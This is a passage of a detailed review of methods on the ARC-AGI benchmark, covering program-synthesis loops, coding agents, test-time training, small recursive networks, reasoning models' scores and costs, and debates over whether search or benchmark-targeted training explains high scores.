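The design of the loop matters more with a cheaper and weaker model. Moghe and Chin compared four designs on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, all using DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off.

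| Design | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers in one step | 15.5% | |
| The model reasons through a fixed series of steps | 30.0% | |
| Separate copies look for patterns and write programs | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| As above, but the program writer can ask for new ideas | 67.25% | $0.62 |

In the third design, five copies of the model study the demonstrations independently and describe in plain language the patterns they find. Another copy reads all five descriptions and writes a program, which the software tests. This copy can also write private notes while it works, and removing that ability lowered the score by almost six points.

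Better selection and more repairs could improve this design only slightly. When it failed, the model often kept adjusting a program based on the wrong idea.

Moghe and Chin concluded that the system needed a wider range of ideas, and they tested this with the fourth design. When a program fails badly, the copy that wrote it can start two new pattern-finders and give them a description of what went wrong. This raised the score by almost ten points, and about three-quarters of the tasks that only this design solved involved such a restart. The chance that a single program was correct rose by the same amount, so the improvement came from better programs rather than better selection.

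GPT-4o's failures in Greenblatt's experiment were often small coding mistakes, but DeepSeek V3.2 seems to have inferred the wrong rule on many tasks. A loop that only corrects code can't help much when the rule is wrong.

### Coding agents in ARC Prize 2026

Entrants in the yearly Kaggle competition couldn't use the commercial models behind Poetiq's results. The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24.03%, from NVARC, which relied mainly on a trained network. ARC Prize announced that 2026 would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle, and that the top entry would receive the grand prize.

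Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, and the company Tufa Labs came second. Faisal reports that the four teams that passed the 85% target shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

Neither article says whether Chen's system writes programs. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe a program synthesizer, a network that trains on each task, or a mixture of the two. This evidence is therefore not enough to count Chen's score as a success for program synthesis.

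Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It writes programs using coding agents, which are language models that can create files, run code and choose their next step based on the results. In Berman's system, fixed software decided which programs to revise and how many times, but an agent can make such choices itself. For example, it can decide to test part of a program before finishing the rest.

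Several agents work on the same task in separate workspaces, where each builds and tests its own program. Another component, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and can revise the proposed output grids, so the final answer may differ from every program's output.

Much of Frieder's work went into making a large model run fast enough on Kaggle's hardware. His software keeps part of each agent's history in the computer's main memory, because the graphics processors have too little room. It also saves the state of a session while an agent runs code, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole history afterwards. A smaller model drafts text in advance to speed up the large one.

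Frieder also recorded the agents' work and used it for further training, much as SOAR learned from its own searches. One of his selected submissions in each track, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, used a model trained by reinforcement learning. He concluded that no single component explained the system's performance.

Better open models probably explain much of the jump from 24% to over 90% in one year. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family as the model Frieder used, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026 without a special harness, far above the previous year's winning entry. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that reaching the target accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently would require new scientific ideas. Frieder's system passed 85% on the public leaderboard within Kaggle's limits, largely by combining known techniques with a better model.

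## How do trained networks solve ARC without writing a program?

The systems that won the 2024 and 2025 Kaggle competitions relied on transduction. Their main component, a language model small enough to run on Kaggle's hardware, read a task's grids as text and wrote the test output cell by cell.

Language models had done badly on ARC while their weights stayed fixed. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, review several attempts, including one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved under 7% of the public test tasks. They conclude that such models recognize some patterns but struggle with the abstraction ARC requires. Jack Cole had earlier been the first to suggest continuing to train the network during the test, a remedy that most contest entrants later adopted.

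### Test-time training

Test-time training means updating a network's weights on the demonstration pairs of the very task it is about to solve. Three or four pairs are too few to train on directly, so developers turn them into a larger set of practice tasks. A typical system works like this:

1. Before the test, train a language model on many ARC-like tasks so that it knows the format.
2. When a new task arrives, hold out one demonstration pair and treat it as a test question, with the other pairs as its demonstrations. Do the same for each pair in turn.
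3. Make more practice tasks by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all the grids of a practice task in the same way, and by changing the order of the pairs.
4. Adjust the weights slightly after each batch of practice tasks, so that the correct outputs become more probable.
5. Give the network the real test input in several rotated, reflected and recoloured versions, and reverse these changes in its answers.
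6. Count how often each grid appears and submit the two most common ones.
7. Discard the adjustments and start the next task from the original weights.

One practice task can be made from the invented row-filling task by holding out the third demonstration, rotating every grid clockwise and changing colour 2 to colour 7.

```
                  input       output

demonstration 1   0 7 0       0 7 0
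                  0 0 0       0 7 0
                  0 0 0       0 7 0

demonstration 2   0 0 0       0 0 7
                  0 0 7       0 0 7
                  0 0 0       0 0 7

question          0 0 0       7 0 0
                  0 0 0       7 0 0
                  7 0 0       7 0 0
```

The rule now fills columns instead of rows, so the network has to work out the direction from the demonstrations. With three pairs, there are three choices of question and two orders for the remaining pairs. Each of these six arrangements can be shown in eight rotations and reflections, which makes 48 practice tasks before any recolouring.

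Recolouring also stops the network from learning to paint everything with colour 2, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the original task. In every practice task, the question has the same colour as the demonstrations, so a network could learn to copy the colour from the demonstrations and still get the real test wrong.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, measured what each part of the method contributes. They tested a Llama model with one billion parameters on 80 of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, they trained a separate small set of extra weights, called an adapter, instead of changing the whole model. Test-time training increased the number of solved tasks about sixfold. The table shows how much of this result was lost when they changed one part of the method.

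| Change to the method | Solved tasks lost |
|---|---|
| No rotated, reflected or recoloured copies | 55% |
| Training on single pairs, without other pairs as demonstrations | 38% |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 24% |

A shared adapter probably does worse because ARC tasks have the same format but different rules, so training on one task can undo what the adapter learned from another.

Akyürek and colleagues tuned their settings on the same 80 tasks, which may have inflated the gain. But the gain was also large across the full set of 400 public evaluation tasks, where test-time training and voting raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%.

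### The contest winners of 2024 and 2025

The ARChitects won ARC Prize 2024 with 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) describe the team's approach in *Product of Experts with LLMs* and test it on the public evaluation tasks with an eight-billion-parameter NVIDIA model.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on ARC-like tasks only | 18.3% |
| With test-time training | 44.5% |
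| With one answer from each of 16 views of the task | 62.5% |
| With answers rescored under 16 further views | 67.6% |
| With a search for all likely answers | 71.6% |

Test-time training made the largest single difference, but the steps for finding and choosing answers added another 27 points.

The model assigns a probability to each cell it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole grid. The search follows every sequence of cells but abandons a partial grid when its probability falls below 9%. At most 11 complete grids can pass this threshold in any one view, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

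The software then calculates how probable each surviving grid is under other views of the task and multiplies the results. Suppose two grids receive these probabilities:

| | First view | Second view | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.009 |
| Grid B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

Grid A has the higher average, but Grid B has the higher product because Grid B is plausible in both views. Using the average instead of the product lowered the ARChitects' score from 71.6% to 66.6%. Franzen and colleagues think the views give different results partly because the model writes cells in a fixed order, and rotating the grid changes which cells come first. The right colour for an early cell may depend on something the model would only work out later, and it can't go back to correct a mistake.

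The whole process cost about two cents per task. Test-time training itself took 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Both years' winners also trained their models on artificial tasks. For their paper, Franzen and colleagues used only newly generated examples of the 400 public training tasks, to avoid giving the model practice on ideas that appear in the evaluation tasks. For ARC Prize 2025, NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, used larger language models to create about 103,000 new puzzles, then trained a model with four billion parameters on them. NVIDIA explains that lengthy reasoning would not fit within Kaggle's time limit, so the team did it before the contest, when creating the puzzles. During the contest, the small model only had to recognize patterns and adapt to each task.

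According to ARC Prize, NVARC combined this model, which used an improved version of the ARChitects' method, with parts of a much smaller network. It scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model that repeatedly revises a whole grid instead of writing it in order. The final scores don't show how much of NVARC's lead came from its puzzles, or whether such practice undermines the test.

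### One model trained in two ways

Contest entries differ in so many ways that we can learn little from comparing them about whether it is better to write a program or predict the grid directly. Li and colleagues removed most of these differences by training two copies of the same Llama model on the same tasks, one to write Python and the other to write output grids.

Li and colleagues began with 100 of the public training tasks. For each, they wrote a description in English, a Python function that solves the task, and another function that generates new input grids. Language models combined and altered these to invent new tasks, and running the code for a new task produced its inputs and outputs. The team discarded tasks with unsuitable code, such as code that did arithmetic on the colour numbers. This left 100,000 tasks, each with both a program and a set of grids, so the team could train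 either copy on all of them.

The Python writer produced 2,048 programs for each public evaluation task and kept those that fit the demonstrations. Li and colleagues combined the two copies by using an answer from the Python writer if any program fit, and the grid writer's answer otherwise. They later repeated the experiment with better and larger training sets.

| Training tasks | Python | Grids | Combined |
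|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 400,000 from mixed sources, with other improvements | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.75% |

In the first version, the network that wrote Python solved about 44 of the 400 tasks and the one that wrote grids solved 54. Combined, they solved 78, so they had only about 20 solved tasks in common. Two networks can differ by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many more copies from different random starting points. Copies that wrote the same type of output tended to solve the same tasks, which suggests that the type of output, and not just chance, affected which tasks a network solved.

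The network that wrote Python was better at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several steps, while the one that wrote grids was better at judgements that are easy to see but hard to define, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

The last row is a less even comparison. The grid writer had 100,000 extra training examples and used test-time training, while the Python writer could try 20,000 programs per task. The two copies also overlapped more, with up to 97 tasks in common. Akyürek and colleagues found the same trend when they applied their own version of test-time training to Li and colleagues' grid writer. Before this, a grid writer had solved 42.2% of the tasks that the Python writer could solve, and afterwards it solved 73.5%. A better-trained network could therefore solve some tasks that had seemed to need a program.

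Combining the improved grid writer with the Python writer raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that an average person scores on these tasks. On the semi-private tasks, the combination scored 47.5%.

Computing limits can also determine which approach looks better. Li and colleagues' full system needed more computing than Kaggle allowed, so they entered a smaller one that wrote only a few hundred programs per task and skipped test-time training. On the private tasks, the model that wrote Python programs solved 4%, the model that predicted output grids directly solved 18%, and the two combined solved 19%. A model that predicts grids can give a reasonable answer on its first attempt, while one that writes programs may need thousands of attempts, which helps explain why grid-predicting models won the 2024 and 2025 contests.

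### Very small networks

Language models start a task with a lot of knowledge from training, so it is hard to tell how much they learn from its demonstrations. In 2025, several researchers got surprisingly good results with tiny networks that had not been trained on any text.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million parameters. Its developers reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and attributed it to a brain-inspired design, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the network worked, reporting 32% on the semi-private tasks, but traced most of its success to causes other than this design.

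ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, of the same size. The score stayed within about five points of HRM's. A refinement loop that HRM's developers had barely discussed made a large difference. It feeds the network's answer back in so that the network can improve it. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with it did much better even when it answered in a single pass.

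HRM also learned mainly from the tasks it was about to solve. Its training data included the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, though not the test outputs. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM is therefore largely an example of test-time training. When it answers, it receives the test input and a label for the task but not the demonstrations, so it must already have stored the rule for that label in its weights. It can't attempt a new task without more training.

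The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM to a single network with seven million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and numbers that serve as working notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM's score, like HRM's, depends on more than the network's design. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 versions of each task added almost 11 points, and that replacing the task's label with a blank or random one reduced the score to zero. Moghe and Chin report that TRM reached about 94% of its final accuracy after the first of its 16 cycles. Most of that accuracy therefore seems to come from training rather than from reasoning over many steps.

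CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network with only 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It starts each task with random weights and trains on that task alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The training minimizes an estimate of how many bits it would take to describe the puzzle using the network. This again applies the minimum description length principle, but by gradually adjusting weights instead of searching through programs. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks.

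Small networks kept improving in 2026, mostly on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The developer mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The 67 cents is the total cost, not the cost per task. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified TRM scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It also cites a deeper network, trained for longer, that reached 53.8% and 16.0% on the same benchmarks with a single attempt. All these scores are still far below those of reasoning models.

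Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested how much small networks gain from training on other tasks first. They trained TRM and VARC, an 18-million-parameter network based on image-processing models, separately on each evaluation task of ARC-AGI-1. These are the best scores they obtained:

| Network | No earlier training | Earlier training on public tasks |
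|---|---|---|
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |

VARC solved over a third of the tasks using only their own demonstration pairs and altered copies of them. More test-time training helped both networks in every comparison, but the longer version took 22 to 30 minutes per task on a data-centre processor. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

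### A test on new combinations

ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, and artificial training tasks can resemble the evaluation tasks by accident. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) therefore uses a small experiment in which every training task is known.

The training set had 14 kinds of task, such as flipping a grid, shifting it one cell to the right, or flipping it and painting its shapes green. The test used seven other kinds, mostly new combinations of the same operations, such as shifting the grid to the right and painting its shapes green.

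Ouellette's own system, GridCoder 2, uses execution-guided program synthesis. A network generates one DSL instruction at a time, and the software runs it and gives the network the resulting grids before it generates the next. The main comparison was with the test-time training system that came second in 2024, this time trained from scratch on the 14 tasks. Each system had three minutes per puzzle.

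| System | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| An earlier GridCoder, without intermediate results | 43% |
| Test-time training from scratch | 10% |

Ouellette then restored the parts of the rival system that the experiment had removed. Adding rotated and reflected copies raised its score from 10% to 36%, partly because they turned some test tasks into training tasks. For example, a reflected shift to the right is a shift to the left. Also restoring the language model's original knowledge raised the score to 90%. Without test-time training, this complete system scored 50%.

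Ouellette concluded that test-time training mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and found no substantial evidence that it lets a model learn a truly new kind of task. The jump from 50% to 90% supports the first claim. The second is harder to accept as a general claim, because VARC and CompressARC solved many real ARC tasks without any earlier training. Their designs and the altered copies gave them useful assumptions about grids, but not the rules of the tasks.

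The experiment's setup also favoured program synthesis. GridCoder 2 had a language that could express all the test tasks, and it learned from correct programs, while its rival learned only from grids. The language had no way to pick out objects. After Ouellette extended the language, GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It combined familiar operations very well, but most ARC tasks need operations that someone would first have to add to the language.

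### Is training a search for programs?

Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as a refinement loop in which the network's weights are the program. ARC Prize similarly calls HRM's network a "program synthesis substrate", meaning that training can build a program in it.

Training a network resembles program synthesis in that both look for something that reproduces the demonstration pairs. Training avoids the combinatorial explosion of brute-force search because the network's error can be used to calculate which way to adjust every weight.

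The result is less like a program, however. A rule such as "Fill the row with the cell's colour" gives one answer for any grid, and rotating the puzzle and the rule together doesn't change that answer. The ARChitects' network often gave different answers to the same puzzle in different orientations, which is why choosing between views helped so much. Its weights seem to hold a collection of tendencies that usually agree, rather than a single rule. This can be called a program only in the broad sense that any procedure from inputs to outputs is one.

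Induction is attractive partly because an explicit rule can be checked against the demonstrations. Networks that produce no explicit rule also lose this check. A network trained on the demonstrations may reproduce them from memory, so getting them right is weak evidence that it found the rule. Developers could keep one pair out of training to test the network, but with only three pairs, that would remove a third of the data.

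Agreement between views was a good substitute on ARC-AGI-1. The ARChitects' search found the correct grid for 76.0% of tasks, and their scoring put it among the two submissions for 71.6%, so they lost only about one in 17 of the tasks for which the search had found the correct grid. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the network makes in every view.

A person can read `always_2` and see that it will fail on a cell of colour 5. If a network paints the row with 2s, a person sees only the wrong grid. Even a correct grid doesn't show whether the network would also handle a larger grid or two coloured cells. A written rule can also go into a library for later tasks, as in Pang's system, while most test-time training systems discard each task's adjustments once they have an answer.

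## How did general-purpose reasoning models come to score above 90%?

Kaggle's winning teams trained small networks specifically for grid puzzles, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Google sell general-purpose models. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, these models normally answer without running code. Their scores in 2024 were low. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 18% that September.

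A reasoning model works through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

### o3's scores and their price

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test an early version of o3, its next reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A sample is one complete attempt at a task.

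| Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

No single system had come close to this score before. The ARChitects had the best open-source Kaggle entry of 2024, but the MindsAI team scored slightly higher on the private tasks, with 55.5%. A large group of Kaggle entries combined could reach 81%.

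The larger run solved about 12 more tasks than the smaller one, at roughly $38,000 per additional task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. In both runs, an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens, so the extra money bought more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize's post does not explain how the system reduced 1,024 attempts to two submissions.

The dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version. ARC Prize now prices the version's tokens at $80 per million, the rate for the later o3-pro model. The first estimates were lower. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that six samples on each of the 400 public tasks cost $6,677, which implies about $60 per million tokens.

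OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. Solvers are meant to learn from those tasks, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. It had less computing power available for each answer, it had not been trained directly on ARC, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. With several changes at once, the drop does not show how much the ARC training had mattered.

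At high effort, the released o3 often timed out. It returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the unfinished tasks tended to be harder.

The model solved almost none of ARC-AGI-2, which had come out a month earlier. It scored 1.9% at low effort, for $1.22 per task, and 2.9% at medium effort, for $2.52.

### From 3% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2

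The table continues from there and gives the cost per task where it is known. ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the top verified commercial model in December 2025. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Deep Think come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and those for DeepSeek's model come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
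|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% ($2.52) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% ($2.20) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% ($0.02) | 61.4% ($0.04) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | | 95.8% |

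Higher spending explains some of these scores but not the overall rise. Claude Opus 4.5 cost slightly less per task than o3 had eight months earlier and solved about 13 times as many tasks.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 than o3-preview did in its six-sample run, at just under half the cost per task. This is a fairer comparison than the popular one, in which the cost of a high score fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 per task for o3-preview to $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives the 390-fold figure but adds that most of the drop came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

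The later fall in cost is harder to dismiss, because DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13 points higher than the six-sample run for less than a thousandth of the price. Part of the drop comes from lower token prices, which companies set, rather than from more efficient reasoning.

The companies have not published enough to divide the gains between better training in reasoning, better underlying models and practice on ARC-like puzzles.

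### Why longer reasoning helps

A model that has to write the output grid immediately must settle on a rule before its first digit. With a chain of thought, a model can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations, and start again if it doesn't fit.

In the invented row-filling task, a model might first try filling the middle row, then reject that rule because it doesn't fit the second demonstration. Filling the coloured cell's row with 2s fits all three demonstrations, but the 5 in the test input is a reason to reconsider whether the colour 2 was part of the rule.

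This resembles the loops that write and test Python programs, except that the model does its own checking and can make mistakes in it.

DeepSeek V4 Flash gives a clean comparison because ARC Prize tested the same model at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More reasoning added 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2. The model had more room to improve on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks also tend to combine several rules, leaving more possibilities to try and more steps to check. However, at max effort the model failed at least three public ARC-AGI-2 tasks that it solved at high effort, perhaps by chance.

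Models can also reason far longer than a task requires. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000 on the same task. They explain that longer reasoning allows more rounds of exploring and checking, though this task evidently didn't need them.

The waste can be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, 96 tokens would cost less than half a cent and 138,000 tokens about $5.50.

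When ARC Prize compared o3's medium and high settings on tasks that both had solved, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer. The longest attempts were the most likely to be wrong, though this doesn't mean that thinking longer did harm, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often. But on ARC Prize's leaderboard, reasoning models' scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

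### Is a chain of thought a search for programs?

Chollet saw o3-preview as a form of program synthesis. He thought earlier language models could retrieve memorized programs but could not combine them into new programs for new tasks.

Chollet thought o3 had overcome this limit through "natural language program search and execution within token space". On this view, each chain of thought is a program written in words, and the system explores many of them before settling on one. He guessed that a second model judged which ones were promising, and suggested that the search might resemble that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, which explores a branching tree of possible moves. He acknowledged that this was speculation.

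He also said o3 differed in two ways from the program synthesis he had in mind. Its programs were in English, so a model had to judge them, as in Berman's second system, and that judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. He believed o3 also relied on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled.

Others think that o3 is a single language model with no separate search, which writes one token at a time and has learned through reinforcement learning to try ideas, notice mistakes and go back. On the day OpenAI announced o3, Nat McAleese, a researcher there, described o1 as a language model trained by reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from taking the same training further.

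Chollet's main evidence was that a single task could take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to the search exploring an enormous number of paths. ARC Prize's own figures allow a simpler explanation. The larger run used 57 million tokens per task because it made 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each, and a single continuous chain of thought can be 56,000 tokens long. Choosing among 1,024 attempts is itself a search, much like Greenblatt's with GPT-4o, but o3 had already scored 75.7% with six attempts.

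In April 2025, ARC Prize noted that models with a single chain of thought tended to level off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1, while the released o3 scored 53%. It suggested that o3 might use some more advanced form of sampling, but called this speculative too.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has since made that argument much weaker. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so outsiders can run it without any hidden software, and a price of two cents per task leaves little room for a large search around it. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, also showed that a model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning without human-written examples. High scores therefore don't require a separate search, although o3-preview may or may not have used one.

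The chains of thought contain a good deal of trial and error. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 writing that its solution might not satisfy the puzzle and that it should "explore alternative arrangements". QwQ 32B, a much smaller model, suggests that each input row might appear three times in the output and then checks this against another row. These passages support Chollet's claim that the models search among possible rules, and they fit the view that a single model does so within its own text.

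In January 2026, Chollet and his colleagues made the milder claim that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as a natural language program". Like a network's weights, a chain of thought is a program only in a broad sense, because it lacks the exact execution and checking that make programs useful on ARC.

A chain of thought also makes it harder to distinguish induction from transduction. A reasoning model may state a rule and test it on the demonstrations, as an inductive solver does, and then write the output grid directly, as a transductive solver does.

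OpenAI has disclosed little that would settle the matter. It told ARC Prize about the training tasks and the differences between the two versions of o3, but did not describe how o3-preview produced its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This is consistent with a single trained model but too general to rule out anything else. When the model came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of purely neural AI, complained about this secrecy in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), writing that he was less confident about what the system could and couldn't do without knowing how it worked.

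### What a code tool adds

Models that can run code still write programs to solve ARC tasks. The agents in Frieder's Kaggle entry do this with Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code during the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The model wrote tools to read the board, predict what would happen and plan its moves. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then wrote others for combat and for the guards' patrols. Another program compared the model's predictions with what happened.

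With nowhere to run code, the model kept notes in its own shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms in the game. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, saw these notes as vindication, though he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. The notes look like code, but no interpreter runs them, so the model still has to work out what each step will do.

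A code tool mainly lets the model execute a rule exactly, both when checking it and when applying it to a large grid. The model can also use code to run a long search, such as finding a path through a maze. It still has to come up with the rule, and a program with the wrong rule can still pass the check.

It is hard to measure how much using code helps on the grid puzzles, because systems that use code usually also make repeated attempts. Imbue's loop, which did both, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by seven points, to 95.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored about the same on the semi-private tasks, under leaderboard rules that prohibit code by default.

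## Can a high score be bought with search or training aimed at the benchmark?

Developers can raise a system's ARC score without making it better at reasoning about new problems, either by letting it try an enormous number of possible rules or by training it on puzzles that closely resemble the hidden test puzzles. Developers have done both, and researchers disagree about how much of today's scores these methods explain.

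### Brute force and computing budgets

The 2020 entries mostly used brute-force search, and together they solved 49% of the private tasks. In their paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks might be solvable with computing power rather than efficient abstract reasoning.

The 49% figure includes every task that at least one entry solved. A real system that combined those entries would have had to choose a few answers to submit from many candidates, so it would have scored lower. The 40% that a single search program later reached is a safer estimate of what brute force can do.

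A person solves one of these tasks by working out a rule from a few examples, but a program can reach the same answer by trying ten million combinations. A correct answer doesn't show which method was used. Search alone can therefore explain a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, but not a score of 98.5%.

Search also makes scores harder to compare, because the same method can usually solve more tasks if it tries more candidates. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, concluded that a score now describes "an approach plus a compute budget", not an approach alone. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) similarly judges o3-preview's 88% not comparable with earlier scores, which came from far smaller budgets.

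But a larger budget does not always buy a higher score. In 2024, ARC Prize allowed Kaggle entrants about $10 of computing per entry, while entrants on a second leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models. The best scores were 55.5% on Kaggle and 53.6% on the other. These results show that a better method can make up for a budget a thousand times smaller, although budgets may still matter, since the teams used different methods and faced different hidden tasks.

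Spending matters even less for some recent models. ARC Prize's leaderboard data include Claude Fable 5.2 at five levels of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 86.7% at the lowest level and 93.8% at the second highest, a difference of eight or nine tasks. The run with the higher score cost $0.98 per task, less than the $5 bonus that ARC Prize paid human testers for each task they solved.

### Is trying combinations intelligent?

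Besides objecting to the cost, Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that o3-preview's score is not evidence of intelligence. By their definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge, but they say all ARC tasks share a structure that most problems lack. Both work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

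According to Pfister and Jud, every ARC rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, so the solver only has to find the right combination. In most problems, the solver must first do something harder, which is to decide what matters. Someone planning a journey, for example, has to settle on factors such as time and money before comparing routes. ARC's designers have already made that decision for the solver.

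ARC also lets a solver test its ideas without penalty. It can try a million wrong rules on the demonstration pairs and submit only one that fits. In the physical world, a wrong attempt often has consequences. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving mistake can cause a serious accident. A robot can practise in a simulation, but only if its developers already understand the situation well enough to model it. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3-preview succeeded by applying knowledge and computing power to a kind of search that would fail on most real problems.

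One reply is that people search too. Unlike Wind's program, a person needs to try only a few ideas, so the hard part is choosing which ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that unguided search rarely exceeds 30% on ARC-AGI-1, while systems that use a neural network or another learned guide reach 72% to 80%. The guided systems are also newer and differ in other ways, so guidance may not explain the whole gap.

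The set of operations is also less fixed than Pfister and Jud suggest. Nobody gives a solver the right set, and developers who tried to write one often found that it could not express enough of the tasks. Pfister and Jud themselves note that some ARC tasks use logical operations such as AND and OR, which are missing from Chollet's list of Core Knowledge priors.

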